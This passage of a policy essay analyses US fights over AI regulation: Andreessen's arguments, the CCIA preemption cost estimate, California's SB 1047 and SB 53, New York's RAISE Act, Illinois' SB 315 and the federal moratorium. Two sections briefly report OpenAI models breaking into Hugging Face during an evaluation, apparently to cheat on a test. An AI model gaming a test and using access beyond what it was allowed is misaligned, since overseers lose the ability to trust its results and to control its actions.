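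Free-market groups joined too. Americans for Prosperity, which the industrialists Charles and David Koch founded, led a coalition letter to Congress in January 2026. The letter, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), asked for temporary preemption while Congress worked out a lasting national framework. The R Street Institute, which had welcomed Vance's speech, shares much of this outlook.

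The Alliance for the Future, a small advocacy group, is the organisation closest to e/acc. In 2025 it welcomed a proposed federal moratorium in *Why We Need Federal Preemption on AI*, published the morning after a House committee approved the proposal. As a nonprofit, it does not have to disclose its donors publicly.

Accelerationists want almost no rules, while a company such as Google would accept light national ones. But these groups agree that the states should not write the rules, which is probably why preemption became their common cause.

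### Whether the risks are real

Andreessen calls the fear that AI will kill people a category error, because evolution gave animals a drive to survive and compete, and nobody has given one to software. He adds that safety advocates cannot say what observation would prove them wrong or how anyone would know that danger was near. He also argues that if AI is delayed, people will die of diseases it might have helped to cure. In his view, a government that causes such a delay is not being careful, because it accepts a certain loss to prevent an imaginary one.

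But Bostrom's paperclip machine is dangerous without being alive or wanting to kill anyone. In a small real example, OpenAI models pursued a goal in a way their makers did not want when they broke into Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test. The incident is hard to reconcile with the assurance that AI is "controlled by people", though it does not show that AI will cause a catastrophe.

Andreessen was partly right about testability. The companies' safety policies name abilities that would count as dangerous and ways to look for them, which is the kind of evidence he asked for. But Anthropic could not tell from its quick tests whether the risk was high or low, and no test can settle how likely extinction is.

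People who argue that delaying AI would lose lives rarely calculate how much safer a delay would have to make AI to be worthwhile. About 60 million people die every year. If AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, regulation that delayed it by a year would lead to 6 million deaths. The delay would still save lives on average if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people by more than 6 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.075 percentage points. Anyone who takes the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% seriously might think a year of safety work could achieve this, but Andreessen, who thinks the chance is practically zero, would not. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the calculation does not settle the dispute. In any case, most of the laws under discussion require plans, tests and reports, which would take far less than a year.

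### Start-ups and open models

Complying with a rule costs large and small companies roughly the same. If lawyers, auditors and paperwork cost $2 million a year, a company with $10 million in revenue spends 20% of it on compliance, while a company with $20 billion spends 0.01%. The larger company can therefore treat the rule as an advantage over the smaller one.

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer then cannot see what users do with it, stop them from removing safeguards, or take the model back. A law that held developers responsible for every later misuse would make releasing such a model foolish. That would be a loss, because students, researchers and small companies depend on open-weight models, which also limit the power of the few companies that sell access to closed ones.

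Legislators have mostly answered the complaint about start-ups with thresholds, such as the revenue threshold in California's SB 53. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Any company that can afford that much computing can also afford a compliance officer. But as chips get cheaper, legislators would have to keep raising the threshold to exempt start-ups.

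Thresholds do less to protect open models, since the strongest may exceed any line a legislator draws, and the disagreement over these models is real. The features that make an open model useful also make a dangerous one impossible to recall. Supporters of regulation see this as a reason to test models before release, though not necessarily to ban them. But if a test found a serious danger, the developer of a closed model could add safeguards and still sell it, while the developer of an open one might have to keep it private.

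### Regulatory capture

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate committee to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models. Andreessen saw Altman as a bootlegger, because a licence would let the government decide who may compete, and the leading companies would help write the test. He compares the proposal with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks then grew larger. In his account, the Baptists may be sincere and even correct, but the bootleggers win because they are better at politics. Fortune (2023) reported that he repeated the comparison a month later on his firm's podcast.

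Dodd-Frank is a weaker example than he suggests, because some of the biggest banks grew by taking over failing ones during the financial crisis, two years before the law passed. More importantly, regulatory capture depends on what kind of rule a legislature adopts. A licensing requirement can keep newcomers out, but a requirement that the largest developers publish their safety plans and report accidents can hardly do so. It also gives everyone else information about those developers.

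The companies' behaviour does not fit the theory neatly either. If safety laws protected the leading companies, they would presumably want them. Yet Google, Meta and Amazon belong to an association that fights state laws, and OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 before changing its position in 2026. The companies may instead want a mild federal rule that blocks stricter ones. That would also be regulatory capture, and Andreessen Horowitz is on the same side as the companies.

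### China

Andreessen wrote that the "single greatest risk of AI" is that China achieves dominance and the West does not. The Chinese government already uses AI to watch and control its population and exports the technology to other countries. If the strongest systems determine who wins wars and who sets the world's technical standards, a safety rule that binds only Americans would make the world less safe, because the United States would be slowing itself down on principle while a country without that principle took the lead.

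This is a good argument against a long American pause that China does not join. It is a weaker argument against requiring reports and tests, unless someone can show that these would delay American developers enough to lose their lead. China also regulates its own developers, who since 2023 have had to register chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public. Its rules are largely about censorship, but they add to the developers' work.

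Some safety rules would also protect an American lead. The company policies and several of the proposed laws require developers to guard their model weights against theft, and a Chinese intelligence service would be among the most likely thieves. Andreessen's wish for open models with no restrictions is in tension with his fear of China, because Chinese developers can download them too. He could answer that it is better for the world to build on American models than on Chinese ones. That is a reasonable strategy, but it helps America by spreading the technology, including to China.

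### The danger of central control

To stop a dangerous AI project, a government must know who is training what and have the power to intervene. Andreessen argues that, unlike plutonium, AI consists of mathematics and code that anyone can learn. He concludes that controlling it would require a world government that monitors every computer, after which "we would not have a society left to protect". Even a milder system would leave the strongest AI with a few approved companies and the officials who supervise them, and a president might misuse unchecked power just as a superintelligence might.

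The comparison with plutonium supports his case less than he thinks. Knowledge of AI is everywhere, but training a frontier model takes an enormous number of specialised chips in a few very large buildings, and a regulator can monitor those buildings without monitoring personal computers. His argument gets stronger as methods improve, because developers will need less computing power to reach the same ability, and a government that wanted to keep control would have to monitor more people.

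Power is also concentrated when companies are left alone, because few can afford training. But the White House's interference with the American testing centre in 2026 has given people more reason to fear officials. Independent auditors, published results and courts would reduce the danger of such interference, and a law could secure them more reliably than an informal arrangement with the president.

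### Fifty sets of rules

The most practical complaint is about state laws. A developer in Texas who sells online has customers in every state and must follow whichever laws apply to those customers. In 2025 state legislators introduced 1,134 bills on AI and passed 131 of them. If the laws contradict each other, a company may have to build different versions of its product or stop selling in some states. Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection by the Common Sense Institute, a free-market research group, that Colorado's 2024 AI law alone would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output.

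Those totals mix very different laws. Colorado's was mainly about discrimination by software that makes decisions about people, so its cost is weak evidence of what rules for frontier models would cost. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) sorted state laws that a federal moratorium would put at risk into five areas: consumer protection, the government's own use of AI, children's safety online, transparency and accountability, and harms from generated content such as deepfakes. Many of these laws would barely affect a frontier developer. When laws differ without conflicting, a company can satisfy them all by following the strictest, which still costs money but less than building a separate product for each state.

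### The $600 billion estimate

The best-known estimate of the cost of differing state laws comes from Trevor Wagener, the CCIA's chief economist. In the CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), he estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion between 2026 and 2035.

The smaller part, $39 billion, comes from cheaper contracts. The government will spend about $1.3 trillion over the decade on consultants, accountants and similar services. Wagener cites the association's own research that workers who use AI are 15% more productive, and assumes that preemption would raise adoption by 20%. He multiplies the two to get a 3% gain, or $39 billion. This works only if adoption rises by 20 percentage points. If half of the workers already use AI, a 20% increase adds only 10 points. He also assumes that contractors pass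 all of the savings on to the government.

The other $561 billion is extra tax. Wagener starts with a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will make the American economy 1.5% larger by 2035. The Congressional Budget Office expects annual output of about $43.9 trillion that year, so the gain would be about $659 billion. The government usually collects 17.3% of output in tax, which would bring in $114 billion from that gain in 2035. He assumes the gain builds gradually from 2026 and adds up the extra tax over the ten years.

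The arithmetic is correct, but the 1.5% measures the effect of AI, not of preemption. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) compares an economy with AI to one without it. It bases the speed of adoption on how earlier technologies such as personal computers and the internet spread, and does not model state AI laws. Wagener labels the economy with AI "with federal preemption" and treats the one without AI as what would happen without preemption. His figure is therefore right only if state laws would eliminate all of AI's economic benefits for ten years. He does not believe this himself, since he writes that without preemption adoption "would likely slow significantly".

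If state laws would prevent only a share *s* of AI's benefits, the extra tax is *s* × $561 billion. Wagener's own assumption about contractors suggests a value of 20% for *s*. If preemption raised AI's effect on the whole economy by that much, the extra tax would be about $112 billion and the total about $151 billion, a quarter of the published figure. At 5%, the total would be about $67 billion. He gives no evidence for 20% or any other value, and does not name two state laws that a company could not obey at the same time.

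The $561 billion looks high even as an estimate of AI's total effect on the budget. Arnon's own estimate, which he calls "very preliminary", is that AI could reduce deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years. The estimates differ partly because Arnon expects most of the gains in the 2030s. His growth rates imply that output will be less than 0.2% higher by 2027, while Wagener estimates about 0.3%.

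Wagener had estimated the benefit at up to $269 billion six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025).

| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity gain from using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Savings on federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Forecast of AI's effect on the economy | 0.4 points of extra growth a year | 1.5% larger by 2035 |
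| Extra output over ten years | $1.2 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| Extra tax | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

The second forecast of AI's effect is much less optimistic than the first, since 0.4 points a year would make the economy about 4% larger after ten years. Yet its tax total is nearly three times as large, because in May Wagener counted the same $120 billion of extra output every year, and in November he let each year's gain add to the last. The later method is better, but the total depends heavily on a choice that few readers of the headline would notice.

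Wagener is right that faster growth would help the budget. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a scenario in which productivity grows by 2.5% a year for five years with full employment. The deficit in 2035 is then 3.7% of output, compared with 6.2% in the baseline. But this supports preemption only to the extent that state laws would prevent such a boom. Wagener also gives no value to the harm that state laws prevent.

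### Do effective altruists steer AI policy?

Andreessen wrote in June 2023 that AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers". Jacobs pointed out that one link Andreessen gave as an example of people paid to attack AI led to a Stanford project that had found many benefits as well as dangers. The charge became more specific in October, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI advisers in Congress.

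The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit to which Open Philanthropy had given about $3 million in 2022. Horizon trains people who know about technology and pays them to work for a year or two in congressional offices, federal agencies or think tanks. Some of these fellows were working for legislators and committees preparing AI laws. In December Politico added that the RAND Corporation, a large research institute, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and that RAND staff had helped draft Biden's executive order.

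Critics saw a conflict of interest as well as an ideology. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, and the organisation had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. If the advisers persuaded Congress to license frontier developers, companies close to their funder might benefit.

Horizon answered that its fellows work for their host offices, and that neither it nor its donors tell them what to recommend. Open Philanthropy also denied directing the fellows. Outside groups have paid for scientific advisers in Congress since the 1970s, because members have small staffs and few experts. Politico reported the same December that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

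Nobody has shown that a donor told a fellow what to write. The stronger version of the charge doesn't depend on this, because a funder who chooses which kind of expert to train can influence an office without giving orders, particularly if the fellow is the only person there who understands the subject. A senator who relied on such a fellow would probably hear more about engineered pandemics than about biased hiring software. Ahmed and colleagues described a similar effect in the wider field.

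But "steers" is too strong a word. The donors helped put catastrophic risk on the agenda in Washington, then lost most of the decisions that followed. The best example of the network's influence is the reporting duty in Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked. Congress has still not passed a safety law for frontier models.

### The two sides' money

No public record allows a full comparison of the two sides' spending, because research grants, lobbying and election spending appear in different places and some donors stay anonymous. By the outside estimate, Open Philanthropy spent $336 million on AI safety research, far more than the $50 million that Karpf counted for Andreessen Horowitz. But Open Philanthropy's total covers years of grants, mostly to researchers, and American charities may not support candidates. Andreessen Horowitz put its money into politics within about seven months,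 though mainly to support cryptocurrency.

In 2024 Meta reported spending about $24 million on lobbying the federal government, OpenAI less than $2 million and Anthropic less than $1 million. These sums cover every subject a company lobbies on, and Meta lobbies on many unrelated to AI. Still, up to 2024 the safety movement seems to have had more money than its opponents for research and for training advisers, but far less for lobbying and elections. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began funding Leading the Future, a super PAC devoted to AI, and people who wanted stricter rules set up their own committees.

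## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in California in February 2024. It was the first serious attempt to pass an American safety law for frontier models, and the state's Democratic governor vetoed it. One of its official sponsors (in California, outside groups that help write a bill and campaign for it) was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction the year before. Andreessen Horowitz's campaign against the bill was its first large one against a safety law. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that contain weaker versions of much of the bill.

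### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the dollar threshold would have changed only with inflation, so cheaper chips alone would not have brought ordinary models under the law.

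The duties concerned "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model commits with little human oversight. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and write a safety plan describing the tests it would run and when it would shut the model down. It had to publish a redacted version of the plan and show the full version to the state attorney general on request. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. This duty did not cover copies that other people had already downloaded, although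 opponents often claimed that it did.

The bill would have required developers to test whether a covered model could cause a critical harm before releasing it, and barred them from releasing it if the risk was "unreasonable". They would also have had to hire an outside auditor to check compliance every year from 2026, have a senior executive sign an annual statement about compliance, and report any safety incident within 72 hours. Firms that rent out very large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model.

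Under the bill, employees could take concerns to the attorney general or the labour commissioner, and the company could not punish them for it. The protection covered contractors and unpaid safety advisers too, and it applied even if the dangerous model was too small to fall under the bill's other rules.

Only the attorney general could sue a developer over its safety duties. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, that meant up to $10 million, then up to $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages or ask a court to order the company to stop. The standard was reasonable care, so a developer that met it would not have been liable merely because someone misused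 its model.

### A start-up adapting an existing model

Opponents said the bill would apply to small firms, which mostly adapt other companies' models by fine-tuning them, that is, training them further on extra data. Under the final text, a company that fine-tuned a covered model took on the developer's duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 computing operations and cost more than $10 million.

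Suppose a large company spends $150 million training an open-weight model with 2 × 10^26 operations, or $0.75 million for every 10^24. A start-up downloads the model and spends $2 million adapting it to read medical scans. At the same price, $2 million buys about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the 3 × 10^25 threshold, which would take $22.5 million to reach. If computing became three times cheaper, the start-up could reach the threshold for $7.5 million, but it would still be exempt because it had not spent $10 million. The example favours the bill's opponents by assuming that the open model is large enough to be covered. Meta's largest open model in 2024, Llama 3.1, had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, too few to make it a covered model.

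The claim was therefore wrong about the final bill, but it had been more reasonable when start-ups began to protest, two months before Wiener added the $10 million threshold in August. The final bill was also untidily drafted. It treated some fine-tuned copies as "derivatives" for which the original developer kept certain duties, but read literally, the definition covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. It is unclear who, if anyone, would have been responsible for the start-up's $2 million version.

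Small firms had a better argument about the bill's effect on the companies they depend on. The bill would have required the original developer's tests to account for what other people might do to the model after release. That might have led a cautious company to stop releasing open-weight models, leaving start-ups that relied on them without a model to adapt, even though the start-ups themselves would have had no duties under the bill.

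### The campaign of 2024

Andreessen Horowitz led the opposition among investors, and Y Combinator organised a letter from about 140 start-ups. Meta argued that the bill would discourage the release of open models, and Google also objected. OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August that the federal government should set such rules and that a state law could drive talent out of California. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose start-up Andreessen Horowitz had funded, wrote in Fortune that the bill would hurt universities and small developers.

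The most damaging opposition probably came from Democrats in Congress, because it meant that Newsom, who had national ambitions, could veto the bill without appearing to side with Republicans. Eight of California's representatives, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, asked him to veto it if it reached him. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who represented the same city as Wiener, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

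Hinton and Bengio endorsed the bill, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members had recently been on strike partly over AI. Elon Musk called it a tough decision but said California should probably pass the bill, although his company xAI would have had to comply with it. In September, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies, including companies that opposed the bill, urged Newsom to sign it.

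Anthropic took a position between the two camps. In July it offered to support the bill if Wiener dropped a planned state regulator and let the state punish companies only when their negligence had led to harm or was about to. Wiener accepted much of this. In August Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the benefits of the new version probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain. The letter was well short of an endorsement, but it was useful to Wiener because it undermined the claim that no frontier company could accept the bill.

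Opponents' best-known disputed claim, that AI developers could go to jail, greatly exaggerated a real provision. The original bill let a company avoid most duties by making a "positive safety determination". The law firm Foley's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* explains that this meant a reasonable belief that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Developers had to certify such statements under penalty of perjury. But perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an engineer who failed to foresee a misuse was never at risk of prison.

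Legislators amended the bill at least nine times. The biggest changes came in mid-August, when Wiener replaced the perjury provision with civil penalties, removed the new regulator and kept only a small board to oversee the rules. He also barred the attorney general from seeking the large penalties until harm had occurred or was imminent, and changed the developer's duty from giving "reasonable assurance" of safety to taking reasonable care. None of the main opponents withdrew their objections. Pelosi published her criticism the day after Wiener announced the changes, and OpenAI sent its letter the following week. OpenAI apparently objected less to the bill's details than to a state writing the law.

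The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article. The four legislators named on the bill were all Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. Republicans held nine seats in the Senate, so its vote was probably close to a party-line one. The Assembly was less clearly divided by party. At least two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, voted for the bill, according to the roll call published by FastDemocracy, which tracks legislation. At most 46 of the Assembly's 62 Democrats therefore supported it, and at least 16 either voted against it or did not vote, which is a common way to oppose a bill politely in Sacramento.

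### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting mainly that it regulated models by their size (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing, but he wanted more evidence first.

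Newsom was right that compute is an imperfect guide to danger. But if small models are also dangerous, the remedy is to cover more of them, which the bill's opponents would have liked even less. His point about high-risk settings applies better to discrimination than to weapons. A hiring tool does harm where an employer uses it, but someone seeking help with a pathogen can ask an ordinary chatbot at home. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argued that it is hopeless to let companies build unsafe systems and then restrict how people use them. Newsom also said rules must adapt as the technology changes, but he did not mention that the bill would have let a state agency update the compute threshold every year.

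Newsom's later decisions suggest that size was not his main concern. A year after the veto, he signed a law that kept the same threshold of 10^26 operations but required less of the companies above it.

The legislature did not try to override the veto. An override required two-thirds of each house, which in the Assembly meant 54 votes, six more than the bill had received. In a release from the California State Senate, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety's political arm said that the bill had "inspired a national movement" and that its supporters were "just getting started".

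### What survived in three states

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise him on frontier models. Its three leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports. Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, on these recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

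New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The replacement, which she signed in March 2026, used much of the wording of California's law. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a third law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026.

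The table compares the vetoed bill with the three laws. Its sources are the full text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and two analyses by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

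| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Annual revenue at which the main duties apply | No minimum | Over $500 million | $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow; take reasonable care | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
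| Release of a model with unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Ability to shut down | Required | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Whistleblowers protected | All employees and contractors | Staff who handle serious risks | None | Staff who handle serious risks |
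| Largest penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; plans and audits January 2028 |

SB 1047 would have had the state judge whether a company had been careful enough. Under the three later laws, a company decides what counts as an acceptable risk, publishes its decision, and breaks the law if it does not follow it. This makes the voluntary policies that companies adopted from 2023 partly binding. Under SB 53, Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge to pause, as long as it published the new policy and a justification within 30 days, but it could not have left the pledge on its website and ignored it.

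The laws also require large developers to report to the state, normally every three months, on catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. SB 1047 did not require such regular reports. This reporting duty may be one of the more valuable in the new laws, because companies increasingly use their best models for their own research before anyone else sees them.

SB 53's penalties are very small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered by the law's main duties. SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train.

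SB 53's definition of an incident is a more serious weakness. The Hindustan Times reported that the law did not apply when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because the break-in happened during an evaluation. Under SB 53, a company must report a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, or if the harm is catastrophic. It must report a model that deceives its developer only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. SB 1047 would also have covered a model that acted without a user's request, if this clearly raised the risk of a critical harm. Under that wording, OpenAI might well have had to report the break-in within 72 hours.

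### What the lobbying removed

A version of SB 53 that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee considered in 2025 required audits from 2030, to give auditing firms time to develop, but the final law does not require them. A later analysis by the same committee lists Anthropic among the supporters, and two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, among the opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce, the CCIA and TechNet, a network of technology executives, said they would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it. Legislators strengthened the bill in one respect, by lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries that would count as catastrophic from more than 100 to more than 50.

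New York's law lost more to amendments. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the version the legislature passed barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required annual audits. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Hochul's amendments removed the release ban and the audits and cut the penalties by 90%. The law kept its 72-hour deadline and gained an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules and charges large developers for its running costs.

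The amendments also changed who has to comply. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* records that the original bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The final law applies its main duties only to companies with $500 million in revenue. This exempts start-ups from those duties, along with any laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has no sales.

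The Hindustan Times attributes the weakening of both laws to opposition from groups such as the super PAC Leading the Future. That can explain only a small part of what happened in California, because the group was announced in August 2025, a few weeks before the final votes, and Newsom's advisers had already recommended a lighter approach. It fits New York better, where Hochul negotiated until December while the group publicly attacked Bores over the bill. Hochul's own explanation was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". New York's copying of California's law also spared companies a second, different set of rules.

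In Illinois the industry failed to remove the audits. TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without a national standard, CBS News reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The objection is fair, because there is still no agreement on what a competent audit of a frontier model involves. Legislators responded by specifying who may conduct the audits and what the reports must contain. An auditor may not have a financial interest in the company, and its payment may not depend on the result. Legislators also postponed the audits from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue under the law.

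### The companies that changed sides

OpenAI changed its position the most, opposing SB 1047 and SB 53 but later supporting Illinois' SB 315, which made audits compulsory. But Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was also backing another Illinois bill, SB 3444, under which a frontier developer would not be liable if its model caused death or serious injury to 100 or more people or over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI was apparently willing to let outsiders inspect its safety work but wanted protection from victims' legal claims if that work failed.

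Anthropic went from guarded approval of SB 1047 to open support for SB 53 and SB 315. The later laws required less of the company, so its position changed less than this suggests. Andreessen Horowitz did not change sides. Google and Meta still worked partly through trade associations, which continued to oppose the bills or request amendments.

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing that had divided the software industry. OpenAI supported both. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would be setting its own standards while national and international ones were still developing.

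Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate AI auditors but do not require anyone to hire one. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with California law must register with the state, avoid conflicts of interest and keep the reports for at least ten years. Auditors may also apply for a higher, state-approved status. A company that chooses an audit may find it easier to defend itself in court. The laws could matter more if California later makes audits compulsory. In the meantime, they may help Illinois, whose developers will need qualified auditors by 2028.

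Nine days after signing, Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raised the possibility of placing approved auditors inside frontier companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. Two years earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits and the ability to shut a model down.

### A fight among Democrats

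Democrats wrote all these bills, controlled all three legislatures and held all three governorships. The decisive arguments therefore took place among people who agreed on most other things, and legislators could not rely on party positions to decide how to vote. Local interests partly took the place of party as a guide. Newsom began the case in his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

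This arrangement gave the governors unusual importance. In California and New York, majorities in both houses passed a stronger bill than the governor would accept, so opponents who had lost the vote needed to persuade only the governor. They could do so through the governor's own political allies, as the letters from Democrats in Congress show. Safety advocates had no comparable way to pressure Newsom, who was unlikely to lose Democratic voters to a Republican over frontier model regulation.

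Compromise was easier because the two parties had not yet taken fixed positions on the issue. Politicians who opposed SB 1047 could still support later bills, and Newsom could sign SB 53 without seeming to give in to the other party. Li could help design the replacement for a bill she had criticised. If the parties had already fixed their positions, a veto might have ended the matter for years. To get a compromise, however, supporters gave up most of what would have let the state stop a dangerous release.

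Republicans were more divided than the Senate's vote on SB 1047 suggests. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* lists at least two Republicans among the 59 Assembly members who voted for SB 53. In Illinois, SB 315 passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, after amendments that met some Senate Republicans' concerns. The opening summary of the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes the law to constituents without criticism. These votes are weak evidence of enthusiasm, because Republicans in Illinois could not have blocked the bill and two of the companies it covers had asked for it. But they show that opposing safety regulation was not yet a test of party loyalty there. In Utah, where Republicans control the legislature, the Republican White House opposed HB 286, a Republican's bill with similar aims.

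## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, Republicans in Washington had already tried once to stop states from enforcing laws like it. Over the following year they tried again with the annual defence bill, an executive order, lawsuits and a proposed statement from a federal agency. By December 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws, and the leading House bill was moving towards leaving stricter state laws in force.

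### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's main tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law that regulated AI models or automated decision systems. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to deploy or that treated it like any other technology. The clause set no federal rules to replace the state ones. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, later said she had not known about the clause and would have voted against the bill if she had, which would have been enough to defeat it.

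Supporters put the ban on state AI laws in a budget bill to avoid the Senate's 60-vote rule. Provisions in such a bill must concern taxes or spending, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas made the ban a condition of federal funding. A state that wanted part of a new $500 million fund for broadband and AI infrastructure would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. Opponents argued that the wording also endangered states' shares of an existing broadband programme worth about $42 billion.

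Cruz said that state regulation would hold back the market. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that state attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators objected to the measure, which the legislators called "reckless". Seventeen Republican governors also asked Congress to drop it. Many of these officials wanted to protect laws they had passed on deepfakes, children's safety or insurance decisions, and had no particular interest in frontier models.

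Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. However, an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Child-safety groups pointed out that a company could use this phrase to challenge almost any law the exemption was meant to protect. Blackburn left the deal the next day and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the ban altogether.

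In the early hours of 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, and Cruz voted to remove it.

That margin greatly overstates how far senators agreed. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 members on the Democratic side voted for removal, only four Republicans were needed to pass it. Once the compromise had collapsed, the moratorium's supporters knew they would lose, and most had no reason to go on record against child-safety groups and their own governors. The vote shows that the moratorium lacked a majority, but it is weak evidence of how many senators wanted states to regulate AI, since Cruz and others who voted for removal kept looking for another way to pass a ban.

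### The defence bill

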